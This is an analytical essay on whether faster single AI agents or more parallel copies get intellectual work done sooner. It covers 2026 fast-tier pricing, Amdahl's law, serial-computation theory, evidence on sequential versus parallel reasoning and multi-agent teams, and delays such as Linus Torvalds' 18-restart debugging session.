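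Those 2,500 years of work would also all be done by copies on their first day. A programmer who stays with one project for ten years learns in the fifth year which first-year decisions were mistakes, and decides differently in the sixth. A million copies can try a million different decisions in a day, but none of them can learn from the results until they arrive.

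## What customers and laboratories pay for faster agents

Until 2026, a customer who wanted a much faster agent usually had to accept a smaller, less capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell fast tiers, which run the same model at a higher serial speed for a higher price per token. Buyers could have spent that money on more agents at ordinary speed, so each purchase is some evidence that the buyer valued speed more than additional agents. Buyers' reasons differ a great deal, but most involve a person waiting for the agent.

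### Speeds and prices in 2026

Anthropic's fast mode launched in February at six times the standard price. It ran Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the usual speed and cost $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The same speedup now costs only twice the standard price. For Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode, Anthropic charges $80 per million output tokens instead of $40, and $16 per million input tokens instead of $8.

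OpenAI added a fast mode to Codex, its coding agent, in March. OpenAI's *Speed* listed it at 1.5 times the standard speed, for twice the standard price with GPT-5.4 or 2.5 times the standard price with GPT-5.5. At the end of July, OpenAI raised the speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol to as much as 2.5 times, at twice the standard price, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*.

A much faster tier, Ultrafast, followed in August. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. It was offered to a small group of customers, with no public price. GPT-6 Astra joined the tier on 1 October, running on Nvidia's graphics chips at up to 300 tokens a second. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) puts that at up to 8 times the standard speed. GPT-6.2 joined in November at up to 4.5 times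 the standard speed. A smaller multiple doesn't necessarily mean a slower service, because the standard speed may have risen.

According to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, Ultrafast costs six times the standard price for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. For the GPT-6.2 models, it costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

An agent that writes 8 times as fast, at 6 times the price per token, costs 48 times as much per hour, so its owner could run 48 standard agents for the same money. The table gives this figure for each tier, next to the rise in cost that the k² rule predicts. Under that rule, the cost per token grows as the square root of speed.

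| Fast tier | Speed, up to | Price per token | Cost per token by the k² rule | Standard agents for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 2.5 times | 6 times | 1.6 times | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex (March) | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.2 times | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast (July) | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.6 times | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast (October) | 8 times | 6 times | 2.8 times | 48 |
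| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.6 times | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast (November) | 4.5 times | 3 times | 2.1 times | 13.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast (from March 2027) | 4.5 times | 6 times | 2.1 times | 27 |

Every price is above the rule, but the newest ones for a 2.5-fold speedup are only about a quarter above it. Anthropic's customers give up five copies for each fast one, compared with about 43 on SemiAnalysis's rack of Nvidia chips, where the speed only doubled. The providers may run their fast tiers at speeds where each fast copy still takes the place of relatively few slower ones, or have better software than the public tests used. They may also earn less on fast tokens.

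### Why the price can differ from the cost

The ratio between a fast price and a standard price depends on the profit in both. Suppose a million standard tokens cost $10 to produce and sell for $40, while a million fast ones cost $50 and sell for $80. The provider earns $30 either way and the customer pays double, although the cost has gone up fivefold. (These costs are invented. Neither company publishes its real ones.)

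Some price changes clearly have little to do with cost. The price of a GPT-6.2 token will double on 1 March, but nothing about the chips will double the cost of producing it, so the current rate looks like an introductory offer. Anthropic's premium fell from six times to two times while the advertised speedup stayed the same. Better chips and software may explain part of that drop, and competition probably explains some of it too, since OpenAI sells the same speedup at the same premium.

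Scarcity pushes prices up. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* reports that in November the chief executive of Cerebras told analysts the company lacked the capacity for a broad rollout of Ultrafast. Cerebras was also charging more for new business. The gross margin on its cloud and other services rose to 46.9%, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth*. Its customers were therefore paying nearly twice the direct cost of the service, and a customer such as OpenAI may add its own margin when it resells the tokens.

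Providers also ration speed in other ways. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, an agent that reaches the separate limit for fast mode drops back to standard speed until the limit recovers. OpenAI can move requests down to standard speed when a customer's traffic grows too quickly, and it guarantees no particular latency for GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, it offers Ultrafast only on its $500 plan and to some business and education customers. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* also sets a steeper rate for subscribers, using up their included allowance 8 times as fast per token. With an eightfold speedup, an agent writing continuously for an hour could use as much allowance as 64 standard agents would in the same hour.

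GPT-6.2 Astra costs 30% less for background requests that may take up to two hours, and 40% less for those that may take up to eight. A million output tokens from the same model can therefore cost from $24 to $120, and up to $240 from March. The discount is useful for copies working on separate jobs, such as the 100 letters, but much less useful for an agent whose requests each depend on the one before. If such an agent had to make 100 requests and each took the full two hours, the job would last more than eight days.

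The largest known purchase of speed is by OpenAI, which agreed in January to take 750 megawatts of low-latency computing from Cerebras in stages through 2028. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in CIOL's *OpenAI Taps Cerebras to Speed Up Real-Time AI at Scale*, is that people do more with AI, stay longer and run more valuable work when it responds in real time. The deal underpins Cerebras's $26.1 billion of contracted future revenue. Cerebras's cloud revenue more than tripled in a year, to $144.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, but the company expects little growth in the fourth because it is short of data-centre space. Its sales therefore reflect how much speed it can supply more than how much customers want. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of its tokens that customers buy at the higher speeds.

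### How much sooner the work gets done

The advertised speed multiples are upper limits. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, the gain is mainly in how fast the model writes, measured in output tokens per second, and not in the time before the first token appears. An agent that reads a long file and then changes one line gains little speed, although its owner pays double for both reading and writing.

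In August, the software company WorkOS ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a long programming task four times at standard speed and four times on OpenAI's fast tier for developers. *When your Codex allowance runs out, use an API key* (WorkOS, 2026) reports that the fast tier cut the median time from 1,544 seconds to 1,052, a speedup of about 1.5 times. The estimated cost per run rose from $10.73 to $20.36. Output accounted for only about a sixth of the cost at standard speed.

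WorkOS also found that the same model ran more slowly through a Codex subscription, taking 2,230 seconds. Codex's fast mode cut this to 1,569 seconds, roughly the time developers got at standard speed through the other route, but cost nearly three times as much. The test covered only one task on one account, but it is a good reason to check what baseline any claimed speedup is measured against.

A 14-fold gain in writing speed yields a smaller gain over a whole job. In Cerebras's own tests on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard tier (Er 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). If the writing ran 14 times faster and nothing else changed, writing must have taken up about 88% of the original time. The other 12% would limit the overall speedup to less than ninefold, however fast the writing became.

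Cerebras also timed Ultrafast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. This is a weak argument for buying a fast agent, because no question depends on the answer to another. Seven copies of Fable 5 could have split the questions and finished in about the same time as Ultrafast, with no premium for speed.

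### When a person is waiting

Anthropic recommends fast mode for rapid changes to code, live debugging and work with a tight deadline. In the first two, a programmer looks at each result before asking for the next thing. The programmer could instead run several slow agents and switch between them, but would then have to remember what each one was doing. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher, Jeffrey Wang, who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task and now finds it finished before he can turn to something else, so the fast agent saves his attention as well as his time.

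WorkOS's fast runs cost $9.63 more and finished 492 seconds sooner, or roughly $70 per hour saved. The fast tier therefore saves money for an employer whose programmers cost more than that and would otherwise sit idle. It is a worse deal if they have other useful work to do in the meantime. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, so even if the price of all usage rose sixfold, the total would be $600 to $1,200, still much less than a typical software salary.

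Customers on the phone and shoppers at a checkout also wait for answers, and OpenAI lists both among the uses of Ultrafast. Their demand for speed has a limit, because once an answer arrives before their attention wanders, a further tenfold speedup is hard to notice.

Developers can still use the extra speed by having the agent do more before it answers. Hamidou Dia of Google Cloud says in Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* that some of Google's development teams have a time budget for a process, say ten seconds. If they get it down to five, they can use the other five for something else. The person waits just as long and gets a better result, so limited human patience doesn't have to limit the demand for serial speed.

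### When events or rivals won't wait

An outage costs money for as long as it lasts, even if nobody is waiting at a screen. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast to read logs, trace faults and help prepare a fix while the system is still failing. More copies could read more of the logs, but they couldn't run the checks in parallel, because each check depends on the result of the last. The engineers still make the judgements and deploy the fix, so their speed soon limits how quickly the outage ends.

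A company dealing with an incident needs a fast agent for an hour or two, perhaps a few times a month, so the price per token hardly matters. Writing continuously at 300 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra would produce about a million tokens in an hour, for $324 plus the cost of input. A company that loses thousands of dollars a minute during an outage would pay far more than that.

Competition is potentially a much larger source of demand. A trader can make money by interpreting an announcement a second before everyone else, but may make nothing if they are a second late. A security team likewise has to close a hole before an attacker gets through. These buyers need to be faster than the other side, so no fixed speed is enough. If one trading firm buys a faster agent, its rivals may have to as well, even if none of them ends up better off.

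In its announcement, OpenAI described Ultrafast as a competitive advantage and listed analyzing market signals among its uses. According to tbreak, the first customers included the trading firm Jane Street. But the reason John Crepezzi of Jane Street gave publicly was that developers can work in a more focused way alongside the models, which is again a case of people waiting for a model. A trading firm with a profitable use for fast unattended agents would have good reason not to advertise it, so Jane Street's silence about such a use isn't strong evidence either way.

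### When nobody is waiting

An agent that works alone for days on a hard problem is the closest product on the market to the fast single thinker that Bostrom and others imagined. But Anthropic recommends its standard mode, not its fast one, for "long autonomous tasks where speed matters less", as well as for batch work and anything where cost is a concern. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* likewise advises against running large unattended jobs in fast mode, partly because they often don't need the speed and partly because they increase traffic too suddenly.

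High prices don't fully explain this advice. An agent writing 50 tokens a second for five days would produce 21.6 million tokens, which would cost $864 with Fable 5.2 at standard speed. In fast mode the agent could finish in two days, if writing were all it did, for $1,728. If input made both bills six times as large, as in WorkOS's test, the customer would pay about $5,200 extra to get the result three days sooner. A company whose team or product launch was waiting for that result would probably pay it.

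A likelier explanation is that few long jobs delay other work. A customer who starts one on Friday evening and reads the result on Monday gains nothing if it finishes on Saturday. Many long jobs also consist of separate pieces, so using more agents is a cheaper way to finish early than using faster ones. Nat Ives of Nvidia also told Journal du Net that the tools, networks and other systems an agent relies on often limit its speed.

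The providers' advice may also reflect their own interests, because fast capacity is scarce and one agent that runs for days uses a lot of it. The rate limits would probably force some of these agents back to standard speed anyway.

Switching speeds in the middle of a job is expensive. Fast and standard modes keep separate caches, so at the first switch to fast mode the model must reread the whole history at the full fast-mode price. For Fable 5.2, rereading a full window of a million tokens costs $16, compared with $0.20 to read it from the standard cache. An owner could reasonably pay this once, before a long and difficult stretch of reasoning, but switching back and forth for every hard step would soon cost more than staying in fast mode throughout.

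Both companies also sell greater numbers of agents for the hardest work. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. OpenAI's Ultra setting uses the most reasoning available and may start additional agents. Many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, although Astra is stronger. Choosing a slightly weaker model is still a cheap way to get more speed, since Sol's Ultrafast tier currently costs $30 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for Astra at standard speed.

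There is still some demand for fast unattended work. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user asked for speeds of 3, 6 and 12 times standard for long autonomous sessions such as audits and multi-step programming. The user wanted these speeds mainly for when a usage-allowance reset was available, which suggests they were less eager to pay cash for them. Angela Jiang of Anthropic told Journal du Net that agents that operate a computer through its screen really need to be faster.

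OpenAI's own researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. OpenAI says Ultrafast is shortening this cycle enough to allow several rounds in a working day. The company doesn't say how many researchers work this way or which experiments they run. It describes using Ultrafast to search for information, query data and summarise the results. A faster model would shorten those steps, but it would not make a separate training run finish sooner.

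A modest speedup could produce this change. Suppose a batch takes ten hours, nearly all of it spent on the model's work. If it starts at six in the evening, it finishes at four in the morning, and nobody looks at it until nine. If the whole job ran 5.6 times as fast, as on GDP-Val, it would take an hour and 47 minutes. A researcher could then run four batches in an eight-hour day, using the results of each to plan the next. Running four batches side by side overnight would produce as many results, but the researcher would have to plan all four before seeing any results.

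This is real demand for serial speed in intellectual work. The agents work unattended for most of each round, but a researcher still has to read the results and choose what to try next. If an agent made that choice too, the rounds could continue overnight, and a faster agent would complete more of them by morning.

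## Which intellectual work can be divided among copies

The benefit of seeing each batch of results before planning the next depends on the serial fraction of the work. This is the share that agents must do one step at a time, however many of them there are. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how the serial fraction limits the speedup from adding processors to a machine. His reasoning applies equally well to copies of an agent.

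### Amdahl's law

If S is the serial fraction and N is the number of copies, then:

speedup = 1 / (S + (1 − S)/N)

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, and ten of those days are work that must be done in sequence. If 1,000 copies divide the other 90 days of work, they finish it in about two hours, so the whole project takes 10.09 days, 9.9 times as fast as with one agent. Adding another million copies would save at most about two hours.

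Making every copy ten times faster also shortens the serial part. The project then takes about one day, 1/99 of the time a single agent would need at normal speed. But this would take far more chips. On one set-up that Shan and colleagues measured, each copy running ten times as fast took the place of 307 slower ones, so chips that run 1,000 normal copies could run about three fast ones. The table shows the speedup from three ways of using the same chips. In the last column, the owner runs one fast copy during the serial stretches and 1,000 normal copies the rest of the time.

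| Serial fraction | 1,000 normal copies | Three copies, ten times as fast | Switching between fast and normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 30 | 910 |
| 1% | 91 | 29 | 500 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 25 | 92 |
| 50% | 2 | 15 | 20 |

Even at that rate, the three fast copies finish first whenever the serial fraction is above about 3.5%. Switching does better still if the serial steps come in stretches long enough to outweigh the overhead of each switch.

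Amdahl's law assumes that the non-serial work divides perfectly and that copies lose no time talking to each other, so it overestimates how much large groups speed up a project. It also assumes that the project's size is fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A laboratory with 1,000 copies might analyse 1,000 candidate drugs instead of one, and the serial fraction of this larger project could be tiny. The laboratory would get much more done, but it would not get its first answer any sooner.

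Nobody has a good measurement of the serial fraction of research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes it is one tenth, and the table shows how much depends on that assumption. The table leaves out time spent waiting for experiments or people.

### Problems that seem to resist division

Some work that looks serial can be divided among copies. One agent needs about a million steps to add up a million numbers. Half a million copies could each add one pair, then half of them could add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Computer scientists call a problem parallel if a reasonable number of processors can solve it in very few rounds, even when the problem is large.

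*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions because each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles might take as much total work as one hard one, but extra solvers only help with the easy ones.

The standard example of a serial problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find the final output of a circuit of simple logic gates, given its wiring diagram and inputs. Each gate's output is easy to compute, but only after the outputs of the gates that feed into it. The problem is P-complete, which means that a computer can efficiently translate any problem in the class P into it. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's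 size. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such method exists, and Liu and colleagues assume this.

Very simple systems can have the same property. In Rule 110, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. Predicting a cell's state many steps later still requires, in general, working through the steps in order. The same is true of predicting the positions of many colliding balls.

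### Why a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model with 80 layers does 80 layers of sequential work in a forward pass, however many steps the problem has. If the problem needs more, the model has to write an intermediate result in its chain of thought and read it back in the next pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering affects which problems it can solve. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers immediately can't solve P-complete problems in general. Letting it write a number of tokens that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, such as 10 tokens for 1,000 items, adds very little. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the size, a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. That may take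 many tokens, since the square of the size is already a million for 1,000 items.

In the proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model evaluates a circuit by writing one token per gate. For each gate, attention looks up the two earlier values that feed into it, the rest of the layer computes the result, and the model writes that result where it can be looked up for later gates. The content of the tokens matters because it records these intermediate results. This fits an earlier experiment, in which a model told to write a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly, since dots don't record any intermediate results.

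Li and colleagues also trained small models to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five items. Without a chain of thought, the models were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, even when training included the correct partial results as extra answers to learn from. Models that could write down the partial results solved the task.

But copies could easily divide this task. If there are 1,000 shuffles, ten copies could each work out the combined effect of 100, and one of them could then combine the ten results. The longest sequence of steps would be about 110 instead of 1,000. So a problem can be too long for a model to answer immediately and still be easy to divide among copies.

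Liu and colleagues also apply this theory to diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. They prove that such a model, if built on the usual kind of network, can't solve inherently serial problems even with unlimited rounds of refinement. The proof covers answers of fixed size but doesn't cover output that grows with the problem, so it may not apply to a system like Mercury 2.5 that writes out long reasoning.

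### What the theory leaves open about research

Liu and colleagues argue that progress in reasoning, planning and simulation will require more serial computation, and that hardware designers should therefore build faster processors as well as more parallel ones. They count mathematical questions among the serial problems because even a school problem resembles a circuit, where each quantity depends on earlier ones.

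That resemblance is weak evidence of how long the chain is. A school problem might have five steps, which a model can write in a few seconds at any ordinary speed. The theory describes how the number of steps grows in the worst case as problems get larger, but it doesn't give the fraction of a year's work in chemistry that has to be done in sequence.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most instances of a serial problem may have a parallel solution in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Researchers can also replace the question with an easier one. A computer can establish that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, which is much harder. A researcher who only needs to know whether a drug is safe may be able to skip the long chain of reasoning about how it works.

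The theory also has little bearing on problems harder than those in P, where the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than the order in which it must be done. Much of research is a search through possible explanations, proofs or designs, and copies can divide a search even when each candidate takes a long chain of reasoning to evaluate. The ratio of search to reasoning in which each step depends on the last probably varies a lot between fields, and even between weeks of the same project.

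### One long attempt or many short ones

Experiments with language models give some idea of how much it helps in practice to reason in sequence rather than in parallel. Experimenters typically fix a token budget, then compare one long chain of reasoning with several shorter attempts, from which they select an answer by voting or checking.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a puzzle on which short attempts are nearly useless. The model gets a list of links between numbered points, which form two separate networks, and has to say which of two end points is connected to the start. The route has junctions with a short path, a long path and a dead end, and the model has to follow them to find out which is which.

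Researchers trained small models to find routes through networks, using different kinds of worked solutions. On the largest networks, models trained to write out a full search, including the wrong turns, found a valid route every time. Models trained to write only the route succeeded 11% of the time, and those trained to write only the shortest route never succeeded.

A model that writes only the shortest route has to guess at each junction. The formula in *Let Me Think!* gives a random guesser a 1 in 768 chance of choosing correctly at every junction. It would take about 1,770 such attempts for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, and each further level of junctions would multiply that number by about four.

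Larger open models showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do noticeably better than chance, and voting among many shorter attempts didn't help. But Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once the chains of reasoning were long enough, adding attempts was a more efficient way to improve than lengthening the chains further.

The short attempts in these tests were also independent, so the huge advantage of one long chain was only over copies that don't communicate. A team that divided up the network and pooled its maps could have done much better, and computer scientists have long known fast parallel methods for this kind of problem.

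Working in sequence has a smaller advantage on more ordinary problems, but the advantage is still common. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks. With equal numbers of tokens, chains of attempts that built on earlier ones beat a vote among independent attempts in 95.6% of the set-ups, by up to 46.7%.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested a model on 456 hard programming problems. After writing a program, the model checked it several times and used one of the criticisms to write a better version. These are the approximate results:

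| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Independent attempts, best one chosen by the model | 160,000 | 45% |
| One attempt, repeatedly revised | 160,000 | 49% |
| One attempt, revised until progress stopped | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 attempts, each revised up to 16 times | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision used tokens more efficiently, but independent attempts saved time because they could run simultaneously. A faster agent would face less of a tradeoff, since it could finish its revisions sooner. The last row shows what copies can add once revision stops helping. The 16 attempts used about 475,000 tokens each, so they would take roughly as long as one fully revised attempt and solve another 6% of the problems, at about 15 times the cost.

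### When independent attempts win

A longer chain of reasoning helps only if the later steps add something. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested small reasoning models by inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. On one set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as it grew to almost 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting among several independent chains scored up to 22% higher than forcing one chain to continue.

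This is a harsh test of serial thinking, because "Wait" gives the model no new information. Zhang and colleagues' models, by contrast, had a specific criticism to respond to in each round. A person told to keep rethinking a correct answer to a sum might also abandon it.

Chains can also go wrong early and never recover. *ParaThinker* (2025) calls this "tunnel vision". In its tests, a model's ability to correct itself depended on how much misleading text it had to continue from, and a vote among 64 separate paths scored far higher than a single path. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to the same question and found that the shortest chains were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. Some of the long chains were probably long because the model had already gone wrong, so cutting a model off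 early wouldn't necessarily improve its answers.

The most systematic evidence of this problem comes from *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026), which tested three ways of building on earlier answers, with three models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of runs got stuck within four rounds, meaning the model kept returning to much the same answers. Some got stuck on a right answer, which is harmless. But runs on the same question sometimes got stuck on different answers, one right and one wrong, so at least some of the wrong answers were avoidable.

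With a single model, building on earlier answers did not consistently solve more problems than the same number of independent attempts. Rance and colleagues then switched at random between the strongest model and two weaker ones. Runs got stuck early less often, by 21.2 percentage points, and the share of problems for which they found a correct answer was 3.3 percentage points higher than with independent attempts. The weaker models helped because they didn't share the stronger one's habits. But they also sometimes led it away from a correct answer, so the final answers improved only when the researchers phased them out during the run. None of these were frontier models, and stronger models may get stuck less.

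An agent that gets stuck after four rounds will get stuck ten times sooner if it runs ten times faster. More copies of the same model may not help much either, since they share the same tendencies. The faster agent has time to start again, and it can review its first attempt before deciding whether to. Still, results that favour independent attempts are a reason not to pay extra for speed, since slower copies can make those attempts for less money.

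### Adding agents to a team

Copies can divide a job, exchange messages and check each other's work, as people in an organisation do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this helps by comparing single agents with four kinds of team. The 260 set-ups covered finance, web browsing, planning in a game, office work, software and command-line tasks, and all had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

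A team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. The best team scored 9.2% higher on web browsing. Every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent on the planning game, in which each step limits what the agent can do next. Team members have to compress what they know into short messages, which can easily leave out something that matters when each decision depends on all the earlier ones.

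Teams also tended to lose their advantage when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because the drawbacks of coordination outweighed the remaining improvement. By the study's measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked the work before combining it.

Kim and colleagues used features of the task and team to correctly predict the best arrangement for 87% of the set-ups they had held back, but their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in scores. Each team shared a computing budget equal to the single agent's, so the study tested the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computing, and it measured success instead of time. An owner with spare chips could give every member a full budget, which would probably improve the teams' results,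 but members would still lack any information left out of the messages between them.

### Why computer-checked proofs divide so well

Two projects in 2026 show how much large teams of agents can do when the work can be divided among them. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, so the agents covered an average of about 625 pages a day, or 12 to 13 pages each if there were 50 of them.

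In both cases, mathematicians had already found the proof. The agents had to rewrite it in a language precise enough for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A proof of this kind breaks into thousands of smaller results. Once the team has written down exactly what each result says, one agent can use a result while another is still proving it. A chain of 100 results that each depend on the last then becomes 100 jobs that agents can do at the same time. The team only has to go back if one of the statements turns out to be wrong. (Axiom's project did expose errors in the published arguments, though most were minor.)

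The checker removes most of the other problems of teamwork. Once it has accepted a proof, other agents can use that proof without having to trust or even read it, so errors can't spread through the team as they did in the tests of Kim and colleagues. The checker also makes repeated attempts more useful. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, at least one of eight attempts was correct on 54% of the problems, but the model picked out a correct one on only 48%. A perfect checker would have identified a correct attempt on all 54%.

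Discovering the proof was much harder to divide. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly alone, and for much of that time nobody could have listed smaller results to hand out, because choosing them was the hard part. Dozens of copies could have tried different approaches in parallel, but an approach often became worth trying only after he had learned something from the failure of an earlier one. That part of the work would have gone faster only if Wiles himself had worked faster.

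Much other work has both a plan and a checker. For example, agents can translate a large program into another language file by file and run the old tests on the new version. Designing a new program is harder to divide, and tests can miss mistakes that a proof checker would catch. Work such as setting a company's strategy has neither a plan nor a checker, and a large team of copies may mainly produce more proposals for someone to read.

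### The cost of duplicated effort

Even when researchers can work in parallel, some of them will do the same thing. Two laboratories may race to the same discovery, or spend a year each on the same dead end because neither published it. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), with an equation that in simplified form is:

new ideas per year = constant × (number of researchers)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

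The exponent λ is 1 if researchers duplicate none of each other's work, and lower if they duplicate some. With λ at 0.5, 100 times as many researchers produce ten times as many new ideas. With λ at 0.75, they produce about 32 times as many. The other exponent, φ, describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find.

A single agent running 100 times as fast would avoid most of this loss, because the exponent applies to the number of people working at the same time. Making one researcher faster is more like making the year longer. The agent would do 100 years of one researcher's work in a year, and if it kept good notes, it would know what it had already tried. It could still duplicate other people's work.

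Whether this makes speed worth buying depends on the price. For the cost of one Claude Fable 5.2 agent in fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast, an owner could run five standard agents. If λ is 0.5, the five produce 2.2 times as many ideas as one standard agent, slightly fewer than the fast agent at its top speed. If λ is 0.75, they produce 3.3 times as many, well above the fast agent's output. Output is equal when λ is about 0.57. At the worst trade-off on SemiAnalysis's rack of Nvidia chips, an agent twice as fast takes the place of 43 others, and the 43 would produce more unless λ were below about 0.18.

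λ could be quite different for copies of an AI agent than for people. Identical copies will tend to have the same first idea, so without coordination they might duplicate more work than people do. But they have no reason to hide their failures from each other, and a shared list of what each copy is trying would prevent much of the waste. Some duplication is also useful, because if a second copy independently reaches the same result, that is evidence that the first was right.

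## What a fast agent has to wait for

Besides the steps that Amdahl's law covers, many projects include time when no agent is working. However fast an agent thinks, it still has to wait for a machine to run a program, for cells to grow, or for a colleague who may take two days to answer an email.

Suppose a project takes an agent 100 days at normal speed, of which it spends 60 thinking and 40 waiting. Faster thought shortens only the 60 days:

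| Speed of thought | Days thinking | Days waiting | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| 2.5 times | 24 | 40 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 10 times | 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.17 |
| 100 times | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.46 |

Even infinitely fast thought would make this project only 2.5 times as fast. The first tenfold speedup saves 54 days, and the next saves about five. An owner who already has a fast agent therefore gains more by shortening the waits than by speeding up the agent again. Halving the waits saves 20 days for either agent, which is a fifth of the normal agent's 100 days but more than two fifths of the 46 days taken by an agent ten times as fast.

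In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern imagines people working in a sealed room where a year passes for every day outside. Programmers could come out the next morning with a year's worth of new features, but someone would still have to test them in the real world and get them to customers. If the room had an internet connection, a web page that normally loads in one second would take more than six minutes to load inside.

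Some waits are easier to shorten than others. A company can often buy a faster computer for its tests or run them side by side. Laboratory work is harder to speed up, and a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years. Other people cause many of the smaller delays. Gwern gives the example of a researcher pooling the results of published studies, who often has to write to the studies' authors for missing numbers. Approvals can also be slow. If the reviewers are busy, agents could help them read faster, but sometimes the rules deliberately set a waiting period.

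### Eighteen restarts

In August 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used an AI to find a fault in the software that runs Intel's graphics chips. His computer kept starting up to a black screen. The fix was to round a memory address down instead of up. In the note he attached to the fix, reproduced by Willison (2026), Torvalds called the search a "debug session from hell" and credited the AI with much of the grunt work. The search took 18 restarts and 24 patches, which added more and more code to record what was going wrong, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug*.

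If each rebuild and restart took five minutes, 18 of them would take an hour and a half, whether the AI wrote 50 tokens a second or thousands. Nakamura (2026) makes this point about Cerebras's CS-4 in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, whose title cites the system's advertised speed on gpt-oss-120b. Faster writing also doesn't shorten the wait for a queue of tests or for an online service that limits how often a program can call it.

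Extra copies would have struggled to help, because what to record next depended on what the last restart had revealed. But more thought might have reduced the number of restarts. The faulty line had been in the code for two years, according to Linux Stans' *Linus Torvalds Uses AI to Crack a Nasty GPU Bug*, so a careful enough reader could in principle have found it without restarting the computer. A fast agent has time to read a lot of code during each restart.

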